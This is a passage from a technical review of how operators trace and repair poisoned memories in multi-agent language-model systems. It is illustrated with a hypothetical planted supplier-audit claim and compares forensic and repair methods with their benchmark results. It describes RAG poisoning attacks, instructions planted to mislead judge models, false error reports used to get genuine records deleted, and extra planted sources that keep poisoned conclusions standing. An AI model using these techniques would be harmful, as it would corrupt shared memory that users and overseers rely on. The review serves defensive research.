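That can happen often, as largely the same team found when it tested RAGForensics on a larger set of nine attacks in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). Five of the attacks aim at a particular false answer, and the other four, including AgentPoison, make the system refuse to answer. The table gives the range for each group across its attacks and two of the question sets. RAGOrigin is the team's new system.

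| | Harmless texts flagged | Planted texts missed | Attack still works after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False answer (5 attacks)** | | | |
| RAGForensics | 2–6% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| RAGOrigin | 0–3% | 0% | 0–1% |
| **Refusal (4 attacks)** | | | |
| RAGForensics | 0–4% | 54–87% | 56–93% |
| RAGOrigin | 0–3% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to instructions in the planted texts that mislead the judge. A refusal may also be hard to judge because it makes no claim that a text could support. The rule for recognizing the model's own errors would have led RAGForensics to classify most of these attacks as model errors.

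RAGOrigin replaces the judge's opinion with measurements. To narrow the search, it first ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question, then has the model answer using only one group of five texts at a time. It stops when at least half of the groups so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen texts.

Each remaining text u then gets three scores. ES(u) is the similarity between its embedding and that of the question q. SC(u) measures how well a small open model can predict the question after reading the text. GC(u) measures how well that model can predict the wrong answer r after reading the text and the question:

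GC(u) = (1/|r|) Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | u, q, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁),

where rⱼ is the j-th token (a word or part of a word) of the answer and |r| is the number of tokens. The software puts the three scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and the average of the results is the responsibility score. A clustering algorithm then divides the texts into two groups, and RAGOrigin treats the group with the higher average as planted.

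This presumably works better on refusals because GC directly measures how probable the refusal is, and an instruction that confuses a judge still raises that probability. Even in a store of 16.7 million texts, the method flagged at most 2% of the harmless texts it examined and missed at most 1% of the planted ones. An investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs.

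One weakness of RAGOrigin is that its clustering always produces two groups, even when all or none of the texts are planted. A variant that looked only at the first five search results missed up to 80% of the planted texts. Each question had five planted texts, so they could fill all five places, and the algorithm would still have put some of them in the benign group.

If no text is planted, the algorithm will flag harmless ones, so RAGOrigin needs a separate check for model errors. It asks the model the question without any retrieved texts, and if the same wrong answer comes back, it attributes the error to the model instead of the store. This recognized 97% of the model's own errors. The check suits general knowledge, which a model may have learned wrongly in training. It would be of little use to the company, because a model without access to the memory has no information about Kestrel.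 If the analyst had misread a correct record, the check would wrongly attribute the error to the store.

Both systems also rely on the user's report being correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker can report a correct answer as wrong to make the software remove the legitimate texts behind it. A competitor of Kestrel's could report "Kestrel may bid" as an error, and the register entry m4 would get a high score because it supports that answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the result before the software removes anything.

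Even an honest report could lead a judge to flag m4. In these tests, hardly any genuine text would support the wrong answer, since few web pages name the wrong person as head of a company. But in a shared memory, true records often support a false conclusion. If the investigator reports "Kestrel is safe" as wrong, a judge might well flag both m1 and m4, since being on a register of certified makers suggests safety.

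### Narrowing the search to a sentence

A flagged record may contain good information as well. If the research agent had saved a whole page about Kestrel, with the correct address and product range, removing it would lose those too. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, therefore search for the planted words within a text. Their system, RAGCharacter, logs the exact prompt for every answer, including the position of each retrieved passage. After a report, it blanks out parts of that prompt, runs the model again, and checks whether the wrong answer disappears:

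1. It finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer and blanks out just those words. If the wrong answer disappears, the search is over.
2. Otherwise, it blanks out up to five whole passages, one at a time, and picks the one whose absence weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Within that passage, it does the same with up to five sentences and then with up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. It cuts the best phrase down in up to six steps, looking for the shortest piece whose absence still has the effect.

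If the wrong answer persists, the software leaves the blank in place and starts another round, up to three in total. A full round takes roughly 30 model calls.

The next table shows how much of the text each system flagged was harmless. These are shares of the flagged characters, so they aren't comparable with the false-positive rates above, which are shares of the harmless texts. The ranges cover five attacks, averaged over six models. Natural Questions consists of Google queries and MS-MARCO of Bing queries.

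| | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 93–98% | 76–95% |
| RAGOrigin | 93–98% | 76–95% |
| RAGCharacter | 0–13% | 0–23% |

The two older systems flag whole passages, so they were bound to do badly at picking out a phrase. Even after Cui and Liu adapted them to do this, between 18% and 81% of what the systems flagged was harmless.

RAGCharacter's scores probably depend on the attacks stating the wrong answer explicitly. The researchers scored only answers that matched a planted claim. GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer, so only 3% to 10% of its responses counted. RAGCharacter returns two pieces of text, one to show a reader and one whose removal stops the wrong answer. The scores are for the first, which the software finds largely by searching the passage for the wrong answer's words. Cui and Liu acknowledge that this may favour attacks with explicit wording. An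 order for valves shares hardly any words with a claim about a safety audit, so the company would have to rely on the slower steps.

### What a rerun can establish

Blanking out text and running the model again is a simple form of counterfactual replay, in which an investigator changes one thing, reruns the step and compares the results. A transcript can't replace the rerun, even if it includes the agent's reasons. The purchasing agent may have cited Kestrel's preferred status, which it got from m6, but it might have chosen Kestrel for its short delivery time even without m6. NeuroTaint's last check has a model read the transcript and predict what a rerun would produce, which is only a guess.

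Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. What the investigator wants to know is how much m6 changed the probability of the order:

Δ = P(order | m6 in the prompt) − P(order | m6 removed).

Say the agent orders from Kestrel in 70% of runs with m6 and in 40% without it, so that Δ is 30 percentage points. A single rerun without m6 would still produce the order with a probability of 40%, and the investigator would wrongly clear m6. With n runs of each kind, the 95% margin of error for Δ is about

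1.96 · √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n},

where p₁ and p₀ are the two probabilities. The margin falls to 30 points at about 20 runs of each kind. If m6 had raised the probability only from 60% to 70%, the investigator would need more than 170 runs of each kind to bring the margin down to the size of the effect.

Copies of a record can also hide its effect. If the analyst's prompt had contained both m1 and a paraphrase of it, removing only one might not have changed the output, so testing one record at a time could miss both. RAGCharacter's repeated rounds partly address this, because text blanked in one round stays blank in the next. An investigator could also remove records in groups.

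Replay also doesn't show whether a record is false. Without m2, the analyst would have had no reason to call Kestrel fast and might not have recommended it, so the order might never have happened. By this test, the true delivery time in m2 may be as much a cause of the order as the false audit claim in m1, and the investigator still has to check which of the two is wrong.

### Going back through earlier sessions

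All three RAG systems would examine the purchasing agent's prompt and probably arrive at m6. But m6 is a conclusion the analyst drew, perhaps weeks earlier, and removing it would leave the false records m1 and m3 in the store. The investigator has to look up what the analyst had read when it wrote m6, find m3, and then trace m3 the same way. Within the store, the search can stop at a false record that has no parents there or whose parents are all true. In the example, the search continues past m3 because its parent m1 is also false, and it stops at m1, which came straight from a web page and has no parents in the store.

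An investigator can test such a chain by replay in two ways. The first is to remove m1 and rerun every step between it and the order, rewriting m3 and m6 before rerunning a1. The second is to test each link separately, by rerunning a1 without m6, then the writing of m6 without m3, and then the writing of m3 without m1.

Testing the whole chain at once quickly becomes expensive, partly because the effect shrinks along the way. If each record influences only the next one, the overall effect is the product of the individual effects:

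Δ(m1 → a1) = Δ(m1 → m3) · Δ(m3 → m6) · Δ(m6 → a1).

Suppose each of the three links has an effect of 50 points. The overall effect is then 0.5³, or 12.5 points. To bring the margin of error down to the size of the effect, the investigator may need about 123 runs of each kind for the whole chain. At three model calls per run, that is 738 calls. Testing the links separately takes about eight runs of each kind per link, at one call per run, or 48 calls. But the separate tests can miss influence that bypasses the chain, for instance if the purchasing agent had also read m1 directly.

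Real histories are much larger than this example. Ameur and colleagues' log has about 25 parents per memory and 58 descendants per turn. A history of that size has many candidates to test, and rerunning the whole chain from an early turn could mean regenerating dozens of records. Repeating the rerun twenty times would take around a thousand calls for one candidate. A changed record can also alter what later searches return, so the rerun may diverge from the original history for reasons unrelated to the fault.

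Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) decided against replay in *MemTrace* because they consider that it takes too much computation for long histories. They add that a later step may fail even after someone has corrected the original error. The final answer would then still be wrong, and the investigator might wrongly clear the operation that caused the original error.

### Searching a record of memory operations

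MemTrace has a model inspect what the memory system did, without rerunning it. Deng and colleagues added logging statements to the code of four memory systems to produce a graph. Its nodes are either variables, which are pieces of data such as a message, a summary or a prompt, or operations, which turn some variables into others. The graph for one long history can take up tens of megabytes.

The target is the earliest decisive fault. An operation qualifies if it went wrong although everything before it was correct, and if correcting its output would have led to the right answer, provided that all later steps worked perfectly. The second condition describes a replay that nobody performs, so the model has to judge whether it holds. MemTrace looks for the fault as follows:

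1. It searches the original messages for those most relevant to the question and the correct answer, and puts them on a list together with the question.
2. The model takes the earliest item on the list and inspects every operation that used or produced it.
3. If those operations look correct, the model adds the relevant outputs to the list and continues with the earliest remaining item.
4. It stops when it finds a fault or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

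The search therefore runs forward from the original messages and follows a piece of information until it is lost or distorted. A second version, MemTrace-OBS, drops the links between operations and records the operations in one long chronological log. The model searches this log for words and patterns, as a coding agent searches a large codebase.

Deng and colleagues tested both on 160 failures from the four systems. Five of the researchers had already identified the faulty operation in each failure by hand. In the baseline, the model received the whole log at once. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 named the right operation.

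| Memory system | Log all at once | MemTrace-OBS (searchable log) | MemTrace (graph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | 0% | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| RAG | 52.5% | 87.5% | 65.8% |
| Mem0 | 5.0% | 55.0% | 59.2% |
| EverMemOS | 17.5% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| Overall | 18.8% | 46.3% | 38.1% |
| Average tokens per case | 1.17 million | 0.30 million | 1.88 million |

The better method named the wrong operation in more than half of the cases. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, no method was right more than 14.2% of the time. An investigator could use such a method to decide where to look first, but should confirm its answer before retracting any entry.

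GPT-5.4 named the right kind of error in 51.9% of cases when given the whole log at once, compared with about 54% with the other two methods. On Mem0, however, it found the operation responsible in only 5% of cases. A model that simply reads a long log can thus produce a plausible diagnosis without finding where the error occurred.

The searchable log did better overall than the graph and used about a sixth as many tokens, even though the graph records which data went into which operation. The two were about equal on Mem0, where the difference of four points means little with 40 cases per system. On EverMemOS the graph did much worse. Deng and colleagues introduced the searchable log for systems whose graph has little structure or amounts to one long chain, because following such a graph link by link is slow. This result concerns how a model should explore a history. An investigator still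 needs the graph's links to know which records to test by replay.

MemTrace would be less help with an attack like the one on Kestrel. It needs the correct answer to choose its starting points, and an investigator who already knows that Kestrel never passed an audit can search the store for audit claims and find m1 directly. It also looks for an operation that went wrong, whereas the Kestrel agents all acted reasonably on what they had read. The only step one could fault is storing a website's claim as established fact. The failures in the benchmark came from ordinary use, with typical causes such as lost information and poor retrieval, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the method would find a planted claim.

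For the company, the log of what each agent had read is the most useful starting point. It leads from a1 to m6, from m6 to m3, and from m3 to m1 and m2, and a few dozen reruns can test whether each link had any influence. Both m1 and m2 match their sources, so nothing in the store shows that only one of them is true. The investigator then has to look outside the memory, and can ask the supplier to confirm the delivery time and the auditor whether the audit took place.

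## Deciding which conclusions fall and which still stand

Suppose the company establishes that an outsider planted the page behind m1. The root is then m1, and the simplest rule is to withdraw everything reachable from it: m3, m5, m6 and the order a1. If the log is complete, this rule withdraws every contaminated conclusion. But it also withdraws m5, "Kestrel may bid", although the entry in the national register is enough to support it.

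In a real memory store, the rule could remove many conclusions, because logging everything in the prompt as a source can give a single record dozens of descendants. Many of them probably depend little on that record. To keep those, the company has to know which records each conclusion depends on.

### Beliefs stored with their reasons

Jon Doyle addressed this problem in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). His program stores each belief with its justifications. A justification J has a list of beliefs that must hold, in(J), and a list of beliefs that must not hold, out(J). The program labels a belief b as IN if at least one of its justifications is satisfied:

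IN(b) ⟺ ∃J : every x in in(J) is IN and every y in out(J) is OUT.

In the Kestrel example, m3 has one justification, which requires both m1 and m2. m5 has two, one requiring m1 and the other m4. When the company marks m1 as OUT, m3 loses its only justification, and then so does m6. m5 stays IN because it still has the justification that requires m4. The program deletes nothing, so it can restore m3 if m1 proves true.

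Doyle also required a chain of reasons to end somewhere outside the conclusion it supports. If the analyst later cites m6, "prefer Kestrel", as a further reason for m3, then m3 and m6 support each other, and without Doyle's requirement each would keep the other IN after m1 is retracted. Such a loop can form in a store whose links point to a record's current contents, but not in a graph of fixed versions, where a version's parents always exist before it does.

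The out-list covers reasons that contain an "unless". Suppose the company inspects a supplier's valves on delivery unless the supplier has passed a safety audit. While m1 is IN, the instruction to inspect Kestrel's valves is OUT. Retracting m1 should bring the instruction back, but a search for m1's descendants would miss it because no agent wrote it down.

Doyle's labels describe one state of belief at a time. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) instead labels each conclusion with the minimal sets of assumptions that suffice to derive it. The label of m3 is {{m1, m2}} and that of m5 is {{m1}, {m4}}. A conclusion stands as long as every assumption in at least one of its sets holds. The company can therefore work out the consequences of every possible answer while it is still waiting to hear from the auditor and the supplier. m3 falls if either m1 or m2 is false, and m5 falls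 only if both m1 and m4 are false. But the labels can become very long. A conclusion that needs ten facts, each available from two sources, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets.

### Solving the example with polynomials

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, gave database researchers an algebra for the same purpose. Each source record gets a variable. Multiplication means that a result needs both records, and addition means that either is enough. The Kestrel records become

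m3 = m1 · m2
m5 = m1 + m4
m6 = m3
a1 = m6.

A variable is 1 while its record is good and 0 once the company withdraws it. A conclusion stands if its value isn't zero. Setting m1 to 0 and leaving m2 and m4 at 1 gives

m3 = 0 · 1 = 0
m5 = 0 + 1 = 1
m6 = 0
a1 = 0.

So m3 and m6 fall, m5 stands, and the order has lost its justification, although it still exists in the supplier's system.

The same formulas work with other values. If the company merely doubts the web page, it can assign each source a trust level between 0 and 1, replace multiplication with the minimum and addition with the maximum, and evaluate the formulas again. With 0.2 for m1, 0.9 for m2 and 0.95 for m4, the result is 0.2 for m3 and 0.95 for m5. A formula can also be much shorter than de Kleer's labels. The formula for the conclusion with 1,024 minimal sets is a product of ten brackets, each with two variables. However, the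 original theory covers only queries that combine existing records, so it has no equivalent of Doyle's "unless".

### What the graph leaves out

The example was easy to solve because the formulas were given. A database can derive them from the query, which specifies how to combine records. When a language model writes a sentence, the log shows what was in its prompt but not how the model combined it. In the derivation graph, m3 and m5 look alike because each has one parent from the planted page and one clean parent. The edges don't show that m3 needs both parents while m5 needs only one.

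Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, present their system as a truth maintenance system for memories in natural language. They note that a model has to infer how new evidence bears on old memories, whereas Doyle's program was given its justifications. A repair system that lacks the formulas needs a default for records with both good and bad parents. It wrongly keeps m3 if it treats every record as a sum, and loses m5 if it treats every record as a product.

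### Keeping whatever has some clean support

The repair method of Wang and colleagues, dependency-guided rollback repair, treats records as sums. It starts once a person or a detector has named the set F of faulty memories, and it works in five steps:

1. **Graph.** The software builds a graph from the agent's log. The nodes are user messages, memory records and steps, such as claims, plans, tool calls, tool results, answers and changes to memory. Each edge has a type, for example "this memory supports that claim" or "this step produced that memory".
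2. **Affected set.** For each faulty memory m, the software finds a starting point r(m). This is the failed update or deletion that left m in place, or else the step that wrote m, or m itself if the log contains neither. The affected set is everything reachable from these points: A₀ = ⋃ Reach(r(m)) for all m in F.
3. **Support test.** The software keeps an affected claim, plan, answer or memory change v if at least one item of its recorded evidence lies outside the affected set: Supported(v) ⟺ ∃p ∈ Evidence(v) : p ∉ F ∪ A₀. User messages don't count here, because a request is no evidence for the answer to it. For a derived memory, the software follows the links backwards and keeps the memory if any path ends at a clean source.
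4. **Memory changes.** It deletes the faulty memories. It quarantines an unsupported derived memory only if that memory contains a number, identifier, date or status term that also occurs in a faulty memory and in no clean one.
5. **Replay.** It marks all unsupported steps as invalid and reruns those that could have influenced the final answer, along with any invalid steps that these need. It also reruns the step that wrote a faulty memory, and always the final answer. The reruns follow the original order and read only from the repaired memory.

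In one of their cases, a customer-support agent updated its summary of an order and wrongly changed the refund window from 30 days to 45. The affected set had 21 items, including five memories. The support test cleared four, and the software deleted the fifth, the faulty summary. The software then reran the update and the steps behind the final answer, and the new summary gave 30 days.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the support test, which lets a conclusion stand on one clean item of evidence even if that item supports only part of it. In their example, a plan that fixes a destination and a budget survives because of a source that supports only the destination. In the Kestrel case, m3 would survive because of m2, although a delivery time is no evidence of safety. m6 would also survive, because it traces back through m3 to m2. The software would invalidate and rerun the plan to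 order from Kestrel, which rests on m6 alone. The purchasing agent would then read m6 again and probably place the same order.

A stricter support test wouldn't be enough to remove m6. Under step 4, the software quarantines an unsupported memory only if it repeats a detail unique to a faulty memory. m6 ("Prefer Kestrel") shares only the supplier's name with the faulty m1, and the clean record m2 also contains that name.

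### What the 150 cases show

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted faults into sound runs. The fault was an altered stored value (a "poisoned" memory) in 42 cases, an outdated memory left by a failed update in 34, another user's memory in 34, and a wrong summary in 40. They kept a case only if the fault changed the final answer and had at least one other downstream effect. They ran each method once on every case, using GPT-4o.

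The strongest competitor was LLM-judge repair, in which a language model reads the faulty memories, the agent's steps and the wrong answer, then writes a repair plan. AgentTrace-style repair reruns affected steps but leaves the memory unchanged. In the table, "recurrence" is the share of corrected cases that fail again when a fresh agent receives the repaired memory and the user's last message. The "right both times" column is calculated from the two columns before it.

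| Method | Correct new answer | Recurrence | Right both times | Steps rerun | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 62.7% | 12.3% | 5.70 |
| LLM-judge repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68.0% | 21.7% | 9.80 |
| AgentTrace-style repair | 60.7% | 34.1% | 40.0% | 9.1% | 4.69 |
| **Variants of dependency-guided repair** | | | | | |
| No support test | 88.0% | 26.5% | 64.7% | 15.4% | 6.51 |
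| No planning rules | 71.3% | 43.0% | 40.7% | 15.2% | 9.19 |
| Every replayable step rerun | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 24.01 |

Dependency-guided repair produced the correct answer more often than LLM-judge repair and needed fewer model calls. But LLM-judge repair did better when the repair had to last. It was right both times in 102 of the 150 cases, compared with 94 for dependency-guided repair. Rerunning every replayable step did best on this measure, with 117 cases, but needed about four times as many calls.

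This ranking depends on the model. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, dependency-guided repair was right both times in 100 cases and LLM-judge repair in 99. With Qwen3.6-27B, the counts were 93 and 74.

Recurrence also depends on the type of fault. Of the 34 recurrences with GPT-4o, 25 came from outdated memories, where the newer record was missing from the store. Wang and colleagues count a missing fact as a recurrence. A rerun may have found the right answer in the conversation without writing the missing record to the store, so a fresh agent wouldn't have had it.

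None of the 34 corrected cases with a poisoned memory failed again. This is encouraging because these cases resemble m1 most closely, but they were easier to repair. The researchers altered a record after the fact, so a rerun could recover the right value from the conversation or the tools. m1 accurately reflects a false source. If the software reran the step that wrote m1, the research agent would read the same web page and very likely write m1 again, so the company would also have to mark the page as faulty.

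The experiment provides little evidence about the support test, because 141 of the 143 derived memories passed it. Without the test, four more cases ended with a correct answer, and the share of sound memories that survived fell only from 100% to 98.6%. In a store with more conclusions like m3, keeping nearly everything would give much worse results.

Wang and colleagues compared the individual claims that each method invalidated with those the fault had actually affected. LLM-judge repair reached an F1 score of 0.946 with one model and 0.604 and 0.739 with the other two, all above the 0.566 for dependency-guided repair. A model that reads the text can apparently recognize a claim that has lost its basis better than a rule that only looks for a clean link.

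That advantage disappeared on a second set of 50 cases, which the researchers adapted from recorded runs of longer procedures. In 45 of these, two to four memories were faulty. The judge's F1 score fell to 0.369 and it corrected only 26.0% of the answers, compared with 0.669 and 68.0% for dependency-guided repair. The judge also left more than a third of the faulty memories in place, although it had received a list of them.

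### Withdrawing whatever has lost any support

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* takes the opposite default. Its system, Tether, serves an agent that publishes software, datasets and similar objects after verifying them. A library may use a model that the developers signed with a key, and if someone revokes the key, the library no longer passes. An object v passes only if its own check succeeds and all of its parents pass:

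pass(v) = own(v) ∧ ⋀ pass(u) for all parents u of v.

Every conclusion is derived from inputs, so when a model records that an object passed a check, it also lists the exact versions of the inputs it used. Each time the agent reads the verdict from memory, the software checks whether any of those inputs, or anything they depend on, has failed. If so, it marks the verdict as unsettled, and the agent can check the object again.

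The software recalculates each object's status at every read instead of storing it. When the researchers stored it, agents published 2.0% of the objects with a failure upstream, up from 0.3%. Later write steps had read the stored values, which had never appeared in any conversation, and left more failed objects marked as passing.

The main test covered 2,903 objects, of which 1,364 had a failure upstream. An agent whose memory stored the same facts without the links published 62% of those 1,364. With Tether, the agent published four. A cruder rule, under which the agent distrusts every earlier verdict after any failure, was just as safe but required 0.83 checks per object, compared with 0.63 for Tether.

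These results depend on how many of the links the model records. In a smaller test, the researchers varied when the user stated what an object rests on:

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Failing objects published despite an upstream failure |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

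The agent published 1 of 370 such objects when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed links as well as reports of failures, and published 30% even in the main test. The users in these tests always stated the dependencies outright, in pasted documents such as build logs. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* doesn't test dependencies that a model would have to infer, and the link from "passed its safety audit" to "prefer Kestrel" may well be one.

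Treating every conclusion as a product is correct in this test by design, because no object can pass on alternative grounds. In the Kestrel records, the rule would withdraw m5 along with m3 and m6. Withdrawing m5 would be a mistake, but an agent could easily fix it by looking Kestrel up in the register again. Wrongly keeping m3 could lead the company to order unsafe valves again. The strict default therefore seems better where a second check is quick and reliable. It creates a lot of work when the evidence is hard to obtain again or when each record has dozens of parents.

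### Marking conclusions as doubtful

PACMI gives each record one of four states instead of just keeping or withdrawing it: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. When new evidence arrives, a model compares it with the stored memories to identify which ones the evidence updates or contradicts. An updated memory becomes "superseded". The software then follows the links from that memory, marking the records it supports as "needs verification" and the decisions that used those records as "historical only". A record's state raises or lowers its rank in later searches, but PACMI doesn't delete anything.

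Wang, Liu and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 short cases, each with six memories and three questions. The model found the outdated memory in every case and did not flag any unrelated ones, even one with similar wording. PACMI answered 297 of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 271 for the best alternative.

Following the links contributed little to the gain. Without that step, PACMI still answered 289 questions correctly, and the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.057). With only six memories, the answering model usually had the new evidence anyway. Most of the gain came from a separate check for questions based on outdated information, such as a request for restaurants near a former home.

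The researchers themselves also supplied the links between old memories, and every case had the same chain of three records. PACMI identified all the affected records, but as Wang, Liu and colleagues point out, this only confirms that the software follows the links correctly. No case contained a record like m5, which descends from the outdated memory but should remain active. In the Kestrel example, both m3 and m5 would need verification, and somebody would still have to decide which to keep.

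### Letting a model judge each pair

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies unusable records without recorded links between conclusions. In its setting, an agent leaves a team of five and returns after the others have changed the shared state. For each of the agent's old records, a model lists later events that might undermine it. A model then examines each pair of record and event and decides whether the event makes the record unusable.

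In one TRACE case, a user says they are always asleep by 10:30 p.m. Many conversations later, they mention a new evening shift that gets them home past midnight. Nobody withdraws the first statement, but TRACE marks it as superseded, and the agent no longer relies on it when the user asks about a task that requires being home at 10:15 every night.

On a benchmark of such unstated changes, TRACE scored 52.3% with a Qwen model, 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 54.4% with a DeepSeek model. The best of five simpler policies scored 30.0%, 70.3% and 26.9%, respectively. Removing the two steps that look for undermined records lowered TRACE's score with Qwen by 25.8 points. These scores measure final answers, so they don't directly measure how often the model judged a pair correctly. On a smaller subset, a system that works out the consequences as soon as new information arrives scored 80.6%, compared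 with 58.9% for TRACE, but it used four times as many tokens. TRACE had no consistent advantage on another benchmark, where new information explicitly replaced the old.

A model may not be able to judge m6 just by comparing it with a note about a planted audit claim. "Prefer Kestrel" doesn't mention safety, so the model would have to guess why the analyst preferred Kestrel. With the log, it could trace m6 back to m3, where the reason is clear.

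The next table shows what each rule would do with the two records that look alike in the graph.

| Rule | m3, which needs both parents | m5, which needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, Tether | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| Dependency-guided repair | kept | kept |
| PACMI | marked for verification | marked for verification |
| Formulas (Doyle, de Kleer, polynomials) | withdrawn | kept |

Only the formulas give the right result for both, so the company needs a way to get them. The analyst could write them down, as it did with "m1 or m4" for m5. For older records, the company could use the log to find the candidates, then give a model each candidate with its remaining parents and ask whether those parents still justify all of it. For m3, the model would be given only the delivery time and should find that nothing supports "safe". LLM-judge repair is the closest method to this, and its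 results suggest that a model can do this check in short cases but may make mistakes in long ones. The check would not show whether the analyst can write a new version of m3 from what remains.

### When two planted records support each other

Even a correct formula gives the wrong result if it treats two records as independent when they aren't. Suppose the attacker set up a second website, and the logistics agent stored a claim from it as m7: "Kestrel's valves passed an outside safety inspection". The analyst read this too, so either record is enough for the word "safe":

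m3 = (m1 + m7) · m2.

If the company discovers only the first page, it sets m1 to 0, and m3 still equals m7 · m2 = 1. The analyst's conclusion, the preference and the reason for the order all stand. Planting a second record is therefore an easy way to keep conclusions based on the first from being retracted.

The log prevents the simpler versions of this problem. If the logistics agent had copied m7 from m1, the log would list m1 as its parent, so m7 = m1 and m3 = 2 · m1 · m2, which becomes zero when m1 does. If both agents had read the same page, the source field would show that page for both. But no log of the company's own agents can show that one person wrote two different websites, or that an honest trade journal repeated a claim from the planted page.

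Wang and colleagues accept any active memory outside the affected set as support unless someone has diagnosed it as faulty, and they call this a policy assumption rather than a guarantee that the memory is true. In one of their cases, three poisoned memories (raw evidence, a statement drawn from it and a short answer) gave the same wrong name for a button on a web page. The repair succeeded because the researchers had named all three as faulty. If a detector had found only the short answer, the raw evidence would have counted as clean support for the same mistake. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues likewise observe that repetition can make a false state look well supported, and they don't claim that TRACE resists deliberate poisoning.

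A small calculation shows how much a possible common origin matters. Assume that a web page reports a passed audit with a probability of 90% if the audit took place and 10% if it didn't. One such page makes the audit nine times as likely relative to its absence, and a second, independent page multiplies this by nine again. Now let c be the probability that the second page merely repeats the first. The second page then multiplies the odds by

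[c + 0.9(1 − c)] / [c + 0.1(1 − c)].

With c = 0.2 the factor is about 3.3 instead of 9, and with c = 0.5 it is 1.7. Once the company knows that someone planted the first page, it should sharply raise c for any other page with the same message, because whoever planted one page had a reason to plant more. The company should therefore recheck records that agree with a planted claim before counting them as independent support.

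The company can build such suspicions into the formulas by using one variable for each party that controls a source, instead of one for each page. If k stands for whoever runs both websites, then m1 = m7 = k, and m3 = 2 · k · m2 becomes zero when k does. Choosing the groups takes judgment, because a single variable for the entire web would let one planted page invalidate every honest report about Kestrel, while a variable for each page lets an attacker create support at will.

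Which records to withdraw also depends on what the company has learned. If it knows only that the page was planted, the audit may still have taken place, and a genuine second source would be good evidence for it. If the auditor says there was no audit, the claim itself is false, and the company can withdraw every record that asserts the audit, whatever its source. But if the second website had claimed an inspection by somebody else, m7 would stay in place, and the company would have to ask that inspector too.

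## Withdrawing and rebuilding the affected memory

The company now knows that m3 and m6 have lost their support and that the register still supports m5. It has not yet changed the store, and its agents are still reading from it. It also wants to keep what was right in m3, because the delivery time in m2 is true. Few systems help with this. Only 27 of the 435 works in *Always-On Agents* offer any way to roll memory back.

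### Four ways to recover

Suppose the store has a snapshot from just before the research agent wrote m1. The operator can then choose between four methods:

| Method | What the operator does | What remains about Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | empties the store | nothing |
| Rollback | restores the snapshot, then may rerun every later step without the planted page | nothing at first; after the rerun, m2, m4 and new conclusions from them |
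| Revocation alone | hides m1 and all its descendants | m2 and m4 |
| Revocation with replay | hides the same records and reruns only the steps that wrote them | m2, m4 and new conclusions from them |

*Selective Revocation and Replay*, a small single-author study by Uyar, makes the most direct comparison. The agent searches and reads local files. It carries information between sessions either as separate memory entries, which it retrieves when needed, or as one rolling summary. In the first session it reads a malicious file, and in the second it does ordinary work. The operator then learns which file was malicious and repairs the memory. A third session tests whether the attack still works, and a fourth tests whether the agent remembers something useful from before the repair. Uyar ran eight of these four-session series, using a script in place of a language model so that every run was repeatable.

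The table gives the results for attacks with openly worded instructions. The last two columns count all model calls after the detection.

| Method | Attack still works | Useful memory kept | Calls, separate entries | Calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | always | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Deleting the root | never | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Full reset | never | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revocation alone | never | 0 | 8 | 8 |
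| Rollback with rerun | never | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Revocation with replay | never | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Doing nothing still takes eight calls, presumably for the two follow-up sessions. The repair itself therefore seems to take one call with replay and nine with rollback, a larger relative difference than between the totals of 9 and 17.

The zero for revocation alone is surprising, because this method removes only descendants of the malicious file. One of the series, about travel expenses, may explain it. After reading the file, the agent wrote two records: a note to look up reimbursements in a restricted document, and a correct fact about contractors' expenses. If both counted as descendants of the file, revocation removed the useful fact along with the harmful note, and replay wrote the fact again. A store with many useful records from unrelated sessions would lose much less. The zero for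 deleting the root is also weak evidence about the Kestrel case, since Uyar describes that method as discarding everything the agent had carried over.

With a rolling summary, replay offered no advantage because the software fell back to rollback every time, as it does whenever it can't give a contaminated writing step clean inputs. The agent writes each new summary from the previous one, so every version after the attack derives from the malicious file, and the last summary before the attack is almost the only clean input left.

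Uyar repeated two of the series with a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, using separate memory entries. The attack still worked in all six runs without recovery. With replay, it worked in none of six, and the agent answered correctly in both follow-up sessions. Live runs with rolling summaries were less stable.

A short proof shows that the repaired memory doesn't depend on the malicious file if all influence passed through logged objects, the log is complete, the operator's list of roots includes every real one, and rerunning a step on the same inputs gives the same output. Language models often fail the last condition, but independence doesn't require it. As with the sound rule for logging parents, outputs can be random as long as the randomness is unrelated to the malicious source. If reruns can give different outputs, though, the company can't be sure that a useful fact will come back in the same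 form.

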